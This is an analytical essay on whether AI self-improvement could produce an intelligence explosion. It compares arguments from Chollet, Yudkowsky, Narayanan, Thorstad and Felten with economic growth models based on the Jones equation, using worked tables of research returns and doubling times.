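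*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* recommends reasoning from causes instead of extending trends. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, we would start with the energy it releases and the economic effects of losing the region. This works well for bombs because physicists know the relevant laws, but nobody knows a comparable law for how hard it is to improve an AI.

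### Chollet's case that intelligence depends on its setting

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools as well as a brain, so a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more. As he put it, "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

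Three of his arguments concern what a single mind can do.

| Chollet's argument | Yudkowsky's reply | What it implies about AI's loop |
|---|---|---|
| No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so intelligence is always specialised | That average includes worlds without any patterns, and ours is full of them | Nothing. The theorem applies to people too, and they still managed to invent computers |
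| People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world | Their brains are almost the same as everyone else's. The cleverest chimpanzee does not show what humans can do | Little. It concerns small differences between minds, not large ones |
| It takes a whole civilisation to create AI, so no AI will create a better one by itself | In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together | Something, if AI research needs varied people and experience more than it needs thinking |

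Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no human could have recreated it alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. This refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned. But Go is unusually easy to teach oneself because each game ends with a clear winner, whereas a researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea was any good.

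Chollet mainly argued that self-improvement is everywhere and does not lead to an explosion. Robots help to make better robots, empires use their armies to seize the resources to raise larger ones, and investors reinvest their profits. He thought our tools and institutions had long been improving our ability to design AI, and that better brains would be just one more part of this process. If one part of a system improves quickly, other parts become bottlenecks, so he believed that progress in practice is linear or levels off.

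Yudkowsky accepted that the world is full of such loops, but he objected to inferring from them that AI will be no different. A nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, and it runs much faster than an investment account. His logic is right, because Chollet's examples show that loops are common but do not measure the loop in AI research. The claim that real systems cannot keep growing exponentially is wrong, since the world economy has done so for a long time. But that growth depended on more people and capital, so it does not show that AI would accelerate without more chips.

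Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but could not do any new physics or biology experiments. He guessed, from intuition alone, that progress might speed up by a factor of fifty. That estimate allows for large bottlenecks and still leaves a very large effect. Chollet would need to show that the bottlenecks would remove nearly all of the gain.

### Whether science itself is a warning

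Chollet's most relevant example is science, because AI research is a kind of science. In *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), he observed that the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in fifty years. Each discovery also gave later scientists better tools. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. If a growing, self-improving workforce produces only steady progress, each further step must be getting much harder.

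This is evidence of how strong the loop is, as well as how common such loops are. But it is imprecise, because there is no agreed unit for how much physics people understand. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from scratch. AI that can be copied would avoid the second problem. Economists have since measured falling research productivity in particular industries, which is stronger evidence than either man's impression.

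Chollet supported his view with a small simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same total effort available, and choose the most valuable remaining discoveries they can make with it. Over 100 trials, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points on average, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet described the decline as exponential and concluded that even exponentially growing resources bring only linear progress.

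But these three numbers do not fall exponentially. The second researcher achieved 39 percent as much as the first, and another fall of the same proportion would have left the third with 120 points instead of 246. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to what we would see if total progress grew with the square root of total effort, so that four times the effort gave twice the progress. Under that rule, exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress at half the rate, until the good discoveries began to run out.

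Chollet's second model describes an AI that researches AI and builds each finding into itself. He assumed that every discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the last, so their total value is finite and the AI must eventually stagnate. Chollet acknowledged that its progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. The model is therefore compatible with an explosion that ends far above human ability, and it contains no estimate of where progress would end.

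### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent version of this view comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" placed AI in the tradition of electricity, the car and the internet. They compare AI's likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

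Narayanan described how AI is adopted in stages in a keynote lecture at a machine learning conference in July 2026, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). First, AI models become more capable. Companies then turn the models into products, and early users learn to work with them. Finally, whole organisations rearrange themselves around the technology, which takes decades. For example, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and gained little. Developing factories that made full use of electricity took forty years and involved new layouts, new ways of training workers and new labour laws.

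This is a strong argument that AI's effects on the economy will lag behind its capabilities. It applies less to a loop inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research long before hospitals or law firms have adapted to the last one. Narayanan seems to allow for this. Although he had earlier told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns, he said in the keynote that the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

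Narayanan addressed the loop more directly in a note about a chart of how far Anthropic has automated its work. He argued that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that none of these amounts to faster progress, let alone an explosion. His precedent is software companies, many of which now use AI to write nearly all of their code but still need people. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

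This evidence is more relevant than Engelbart or electricity because it concerns AI in a kind of work that AI labs do. But people who expect an explosion could predict the same result, because they expect large gains only when AI takes over the rest of the job.

Narayanan doubts that AI will take over all the work. He expects it to do whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to put into words. He adds that science may not speed up even if scientists do. By most measures, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed, and AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

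Narayanan also welcomes the human bottleneck because it helps people stay in control, and he suggests regulating fully closed loops in which they might lose control. That proposal makes sense only if such loops are possible, so he is partly predicting that people will remain in the process and partly arguing that they should.

### Where the "self" begins and ends

In November 2026 the writer Eryk Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) draws on a technical paper's point that every improvement loop needs a signal that stands in for human judgement. Developers have trained models on code and mathematics, where a computer can often provide that signal, but that doesn't mean the models are improving at everything else needed to build a successor, such as deciding which questions are worth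 asking.

Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until it howls. Many AI agents are copies with the same training, so they may keep returning to the same ideas. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could build and run experiments, but they used feedback poorly and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

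These results suggest that the self-improvement loop could not yet be closed in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence that it will stay open, since they describe only particular models from that time. Narayanan's own team found that models had similar weaknesses in open-ended research, but he leaves these out of his argument because developers might soon overcome them.

We can partly choose what counts as the "self" in self-improving AI. It can be human civilisation, an AI company with its staff, or a single model working alone, but we can't learn how fast AI will progress by choosing one of them.

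The choice can still affect policy. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. But it also raises the concern that fear of runaway self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger, although researchers have worked this way for a long time.

Ramez Naam, who described Intel's loop in 2010, has since tried to estimate how strong AI's is. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he calculates from the best current data that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He says that he could be wrong and that everyone needs better data. This kind of estimate could show that AI's loop is weak if the numbers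 behind it are sound, whereas a comparison with Engelbart or electricity could not.

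## The case that the answer depends on the returns to research

Naam and the economists who study technological growth treat the strength of AI's self-improvement loop as a quantity to measure. The economists assume that a technology helps to build its successor, and ask how much of the research it can do itself and how much progress extra research brings. On this view, AI would differ from chips only if it supplied researchers' labour, the scarcest input to research, and only if that labour kept producing large enough gains after the easy ideas had been found.

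### The Jones equation

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of capability takes half as much computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that represents how productive each researcher is.

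The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research progresses when more people work on it. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, twice as many make only about 1.5 times as much, and ten times as many make about four times as much. Progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.

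The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call the fishing-out effect. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage rate of improvement falls by about 29 percent each time A doubles. Better technology also helps researchers, as better chips help chip designers, and β measures how far the growing difficulty outweighs that help.

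The equation contains the loop that Naam described at Intel, since A appears on both sides. But whenever β is above 0, the loop is too weak for a constant staff to sustain even a steady percentage growth rate. Firms have made up the difference by hiring. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-larger research effort.

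The supply of human researchers grows slowly, no matter how much chips improve. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They argue that if AI did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

Technology has increased the supply of inventors before. For most of human history, better ways of getting food allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. In his equations for this process, population reaches infinity at a finite date. That did not happen, partly because richer societies began to have smaller families. So growth can accelerate for a long time when inventions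 lead to more inventors, but the acceleration can also stop for a reason the equations leave out.

### When the invention supplies the researchers

Suppose that AI does all the research and does it as well as people. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C·A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C·A in place of L in the Jones equation gives

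dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen from 1−β to 1+λ−β. Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Progress therefore accelerates when the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1. A return of 1.2 means that each doubling of research effort eventually leads to 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Since each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, it eventually leads to 1.2 further doublings of efficiency.

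With AI doing the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6, that factor is about 0.93 when β is 0.5 and about 1.15 when β is 0.8. Every case in the table starts with a doubling that takes a year.

| Who does the research | β | r | 1st doubling | 6th doubling | 11th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 months | 5.7 years | 32 years |
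| AI on a fixed number of chips | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| A fixed number of people | 0.8 | 0.75 | 12 months | 16 years | 256 years |
| AI on a fixed number of chips | 0.8 | 0.75 | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years |

A fairly small change in β separates a loop that speeds up from one that slows down. But automation makes an enormous difference in both cases, and it can transform the field even when the loop is too weak for an explosion. In the case where progress slows down, the eleventh doubling takes AI four years, when it would have taken the original human team 256.

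A return above 1 also does not guarantee a fast explosion. In the accelerating case, the pace of progress takes seven and a half years to double, by which time efficiency has risen about a thousandfold. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. The scenario in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half needs a much larger difference than the one in the table.

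Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, r, from past growth. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubled every twelve months and efficiency doubled every ten months, r would be 1.2. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer whether the loop would explode.

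Past growth is an uncertain guide to future growth here because the historical figures come from companies with at most thousands of researchers, while the forecast is about millions of AI copies. If λ stays at 0.6, going from a thousand researchers to a million makes progress 63 times as fast. But if most of the extra copies repeat what others are already doing, λ is lower at that scale, and so is the return to research. Epoch AI warns that such limits on doing research in parallel could delay an explosion.

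### Partial automation

The derivation above assumes that AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers companies where people and AI work together. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input. For example, if 1 percent more research labour produces 0.6 percent more improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.6.

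In their basic model, better algorithms affect the flow of further improvements along two routes. One is direct, because the current state of the technology makes the next advance easier or harder. In the Jones equation this elasticity is 1−β. The other route, which they call the core feedback loop, runs through AI: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research. To find the strength of a route, they multiply the elasticities along it. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

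direct effect + core feedback loop > 1

When AI does all the research, the two cases in the table give 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition agrees with the earlier result.

The condition also applies to chips. Suppose, for illustration, that making chips 1 percent better has the same effect as adding 0.1 percent more design effort. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the core loop contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and adding β brings the sum to 0.56. For the sum to exceed 1, a 1 percent gain in the technology would have to add more than 0.83 percent to research effort. A design tool cannot add nearly that much while people do most of the designing, but an AI that does nearly all the research might. The economists' answer to the chip puzzle is that the same condition applies to chips and AI, but AI has a chance of meeting it because it could provide so much more of the effort.

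Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explosion under this condition. The case with a sum of 0.8 is fully automated but does not explode. In the other case, the loop would sustain itself even if a 1 percent gain in efficiency added only 0.9 percent to research effort, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.04, which is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for 2026 and found that the loop was below the threshold but getting stronger.

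An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A company could, in principle, measure how much more research gets done when its models improve. But this is the hardest elasticity to estimate in practice, because researchers understand so little about how AI's abilities differ from people's.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves, which would produce a growth spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process cuts the total from 100 units to 75, and doubling it again cuts the total to 62.5. However many doublings follow, the total never falls below 50, so training as a whole never becomes more than twice as efficient.

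Some improvements also have their own low limits. If code already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, further optimization can at most double that performance. Since AI is likely to help most with this kind of work, where results are easy to check, an early acceleration might come from gains that soon run out.

### Acceleration that stays inside the lab

The condition for an explosion includes only the abilities AI needs to improve its own algorithms, not skills such as running a school or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues use this to show how narrow capabilities could accelerate without a matching acceleration in the broad ones that matter for the economy.

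If the sum is 1.1, efficiency grows twice as fast after it has doubled ten times. Over the same period, the amount each further gain in efficiency adds to AI's broad capabilities might fall to a quarter of what it was at the start, perhaps because developers have little data on practical work. Broad capabilities would then be improving half as fast as at the start, even though the algorithms were improving twice as fast.

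Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might then solve long-standing problems in mathematics and find new materials by computation, while making slow progress in messier fields. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

But the separation might not last. A system built to do well on narrow tests could discover how to make AI learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use it, which would help almost everywhere. The division between narrow and broad capabilities is also a simplification. Programming belongs to both, since it improves AI and is valuable to nearly every business.

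### Loops through hardware, money and other companies

The loop described so far runs only through software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

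Feedback loops that would each slow down alone can sustain one another. Suppose software that is 1 percent better leads to 0.8 percent more software improvements a month and 0.3 percent more hardware improvements, and hardware that is 1 percent better leads to 0.8 percent more hardware improvements and 0.3 percent more software improvements. If only software improves, its progress slows because 0.8 is below 1. If both improve by 1 percent, each gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent more improvements, and both accelerate. The 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix containing these four effects, and it measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself. For larger networks, economists build the same kind of matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

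In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated and that 5 percent of research in other sectors is automated. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The simulation shows how much a little automation in other sectors could add, but the six-year result depends on the assumption that software research is fully automated, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

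The economic loop is the least unusual of these feedback loops. The maker of any successful product can spend its earnings on developing a better one, as Intel did for decades. An AI company does the same when it uses revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop. AI would be exceptional here only if its effect on output were unusually large.

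Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that an industry can have a self-amplifying loop even if no company in it does. One lab's discovery improves another lab's tools, that lab's results reach a third through papers, software or new employees, and some of the gains return to the first lab. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from a community more than from a single team, but it makes that view less reassuring, because an intelligence explosion can also happen across a community.

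### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, which works much like k in Yudkowsky's account of the nuclear reactor. Suppose a small advance in AI could make later research 12 percent more productive, but only half of this benefit survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, leaving a gain of 6 percent. If the advance also makes further progress 5 percent harder, the reproduction number is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, and improvements grow from one cycle to the next. If only a third of the benefit survives, the number is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and improvements shrink until they die out.

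A company could therefore cross the threshold just by getting better at checking and using what its AI produces, even if the AI itself got no smarter. People could still be involved at every stage, as long as their involvement did not lose too much of the gain.

Spending more does not change the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model, because C only multiplies the growth rate in the Jones equation. With λ at 0.6, a lab that gets ten times as many chips improves about four times as fast at every level of efficiency. But if β is 0.8, each doubling still takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the lab's progress keeps slowing. A lab with a reproduction number above 1 could progress so slowly that nobody notices for years.

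Growth is also limited by how long an improvement takes to feed back into the research. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, an initial improvement can grow by at most 20 percent every six months. Adding effort does not raise that limit unless the company also shortens the cycle or raises the reproduction number.

### Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity

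The Jones equation leaves out this delay, because it has every improvement speed up research immediately. It also makes any acceleration lead to infinity in a finite time. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the speed of progress is proportional to A^1.1, and all the future doublings together take a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, A reaches infinity in just under 15 years.

Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to A log A, efficiency squares at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite in a finite time. This could happen if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows.

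Ord concedes that only a narrow range of equations like these produce growth of this kind. A little duplicated work or extra difficulty could easily push the process out of that range. The case for expecting such growth becomes much stronger once the model includes the generation time, which is how long each trip around the loop takes.

AI improves in steps, because a company must design, train, test and deploy each new system before it can contribute to the next one. If each cycle takes six months, only eight fit into four years. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total after four years is finite, even if efficiency squares every time.

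Singular growth in a stepwise process therefore has two requirements. Generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite. If generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their times also approach zero, but the total grows without limit, so the process never reaches infinity at a finite date.

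The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. If generation times shrink quickly enough, a process can reach infinity in a finite time by adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, because the sum of those gains has no limit, but no rate of improvement per generation is enough if the times shrink too slowly. Ord's argument also implies that a shrinking doubling time can mislead. If efficiency squares every six months, each doubling takes less and less time on average, but the generation time stays at six months.

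### A floor under the generation time

In Solomonoff's 1985 example, speed doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in 6 months, and so on, reaching infinity at the end of year 4. The generation time shrinks in the way that singular growth requires.

Suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because building or training something always takes that long. The first four doublings still finish after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks and finishes at year 4. The computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas in the original model their speed reaches infinity at that point.

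After that their speed doubles four times a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The floor keeps their speed from becoming infinite, but growth is still extremely fast. By year 6 the computers are 8,192 times as fast as at the start, compared with 8 times if they had kept doubling every two years.

Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. The loops that improve AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. It can take an AI seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and instructions. Better pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months to develop, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon unless the slower loops also make progress.

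A company can shorten the slow steps by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient so that each new model arrives sooner. Neither method reduces the generation time to zero, and Chan and colleagues, who mention both, say it is unclear how far they can go.

Ord thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. At first people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than in the first phase, provided that each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Finally AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. The limit could come from the kind of chip, the kind of algorithm or a lack of training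 data, so it need not be the greatest possible intelligence, and different explosions could end at very different levels.

Ord's argument makes an intelligence explosion much less likely, if the term is used strictly to mean infinite growth in finite time. It is much less reassuring about rapid change. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

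### Efficiency and intelligence

In most of these models A measures efficiency, so a rise in A increases the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. A thousandfold rise could mean a thousand times as many researchers, none of them more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the process an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He thinks the models may give a lower limit on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

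One measure of an AI's progress can also grow without limit while another improves only modestly. An example is the average number of tasks an AI completes before it makes a mistake. This number is about 100 at 99 percent reliability, about 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at 100 percent. But an AI that reached 100 percent would only have stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, and it might still be unable to do others. Similarly, Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would let today's kinds of AI master fields where no program can reliably judge the quality of an answer.

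Measuring research labour as a single quantity also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, because a thousand beginners may all miss an idea that one expert would have seen.

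Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can handle, from capability, the share of research tasks it can handle at all. Progress on one cannot replace progress on the other. Suppose a lab has 100 human researchers, who concentrate on whatever AI can't do, and extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Tadepalli's formula gives the following results.

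| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researcher equivalents | Total research capacity, in researcher equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10,000 | about 5,500 |
| 90 percent | 1,000,000 | about 9,900 |
| 99 percent | 10,000 | about 10,100 |
| 99 percent | 1,000,000 | about 505,000 |

If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, making AI a hundred times as efficient less than doubles the lab's capacity. Raising AI's share of the tasks from 90 to 99 percent without adding AI labour also less than doubles it, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Doing both makes the capacity about 90 times as large.

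An explosion in this model needs a return above 1 on both measures. Efficiency must outpace the rising difficulty of research, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough that those tasks don't delay the rest. That share never has to reach zero. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is the more likely of the two to fall short.

This is closer than the Jones model to what people mean by AI getting smarter, since AI learns to do things it could not do before. But it still measures capability by the share of human researchers' current tasks that AI can do. That scale ends at 100 percent, so it has no place for an AI that found an entirely new way of doing research, as Good imagined.

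## The case that the explosion is asserted more than argued

Economists can specify the conditions under which AI progress would accelerate by itself. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom, who made the best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion, assume the growth they need without showing that anything like those conditions will hold. This criticism is different from the claim that no explosion will happen, but the two are easy to confuse, and Thorstad himself confuses them at one point.

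### What Thorstad is arguing against

Thorstad defines the hypothesis by specifying what grows, how fast, and what happens as a result. The general intelligence of self-improving AI systems is what grows. Many critics deny that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines will ever have much of it. Thorstad grants proponents both points for the sake of argument and disputes only the claimed growth.

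The growth has to accelerate, and an ordinary exponential is often too slow. Intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to reach a thousand times its starting level. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

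The result is a break in human history, after which our future depends on machines far more intelligent than we are. Chalmers compares the gap to the one between people and mice. Other believers describe a machine a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

A gap like that opens only if the growth lasts, and Thorstad warns that rapid growth often doesn't. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion in 2100.

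Some readers of *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, questioned this requirement. One argued that a few days of explosive growth would be enough, since history changes course once people are no longer the most intelligent agents. The reply was that a short burst would end as population growth did, with an impressive result but without changing the course of history, and that if AI instead reached superintelligence in one or a few leaps, repeated self-improvement would no longer explain the outcome. The reader is right that machines only somewhat more capable than people could change history, but that hypothesis is more modest than the one Chalmers and Bostrom defended and requires less growth.

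### Harder problems and slow parts

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow in this way. One of them, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, is about the burden of proof. The other four are about how research and computers work.

The most familiar reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, spent on drug research. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. Thorstad doubts that AIs doing research would escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not in who is working on it. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large after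 many rounds of self-improvement.

That is true, but the workforce also compounds. In the Jones growth model with λ at 0.6, AI researchers on a fixed number of chips get 64 times as much done after ten doublings of efficiency. Returns diminish whether β is 0.5 or 0.8, but research speeds up at 0.5, where each further percentage gain is 32 times as hard to achieve, and slows down at 0.8, where it is 256 times as hard.

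Thorstad knows this and notes that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. His examples from medicine and farming are good evidence that research gets harder, but they can't show which of the two cases AI resembles, because a new drug can't do the research that leads to the next one. He can still fairly ask believers to show that the workforce will grow fast enough to keep ahead of the difficulty.

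His next two reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. Producing hardware also involves slow steps, such as mining the materials, building the factories and generating the power. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't keep shrinking for long.

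These limits make an infinite rise impossible and an overnight one hard to believe, but they are much weaker evidence against a large, finite speed-up. Thorstad says in his summary that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, yet the bottleneck in his example takes hold only after a tenfold improvement. How far AI can improve before something stops it therefore matters a great deal. Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the best possible mind. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess about how good a mind can get, and we can infer little from it about how fast AI would improve.

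### Chess and the choice of scale

Thorstad's remaining reason is that enormous gains in computing power have produced much smaller gains in what computers can do. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

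Felten made the same point mathematically on the Princeton CITP blog by comparing machine design with chess. If design ability responds to intelligence as a chess rating responds to computing power, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm and grows roughly as T × log T over a time T. Felten saw this as a question for complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources. He thought the mere possibility of such growth put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion.

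But Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out, so the same record is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Felten estimated that chess programs had historically gained about 50 Elo points a year.

| Years of progress | Elo points gained | Odds against the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | about 18 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | about 320 to 1 |
| 30 | 1,500 | about 5,600 to 1 |

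Felten's readers objected to his choice of scale within days. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that anyone can convert a linear measure into an exponential one or back, but argued that Elo is the natural measure for chess. Officials adopted it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. That makes Elo convenient for ranking people, but it gives us no reason to think that the ability to design machines would follow the ratings instead of the odds.

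Switching to odds doesn't produce an explosion either. Felten's growth rates for computing power and algorithms together imply about a 2.6-fold gain each year, while the odds improved by only a third each year, so doubling the odds took ten times the input. If design ability responded to intelligence in the same way, intelligence would grow roughly as time to the power of 1.4, which is faster than Felten's estimate but still far slower than exponential growth. Chess therefore shows steeply diminishing returns on either scale, though it is only one example.

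Chess may also be a poor guide to machine design, because no one can play better than perfectly. Felten noted that a program that makes a mistake in every second game would still take at least a quarter of the points from a perfect opponent, so it would rate no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. He cited an estimate that perfect play would rate around 3600, with the best program of the time perhaps at 3500, and expected progress to flatten within a few years. According to the 2026 forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, today's top engines would keep drawing from the normal starting position, so tournaments use lopsided positions to tell them apart. Machine design may have a ceiling too, but nobody knows where it is.

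Thorstad anticipated complaints about his measures and invited believers to supply one that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a well-known candidate. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, and it has grown exponentially in recent years. But the forum post compares it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score and rises in nearly a straight line. The post describes the two charts as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If every extra hour on the time horizon were an equal gain in capability, Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all previous progress in AI.

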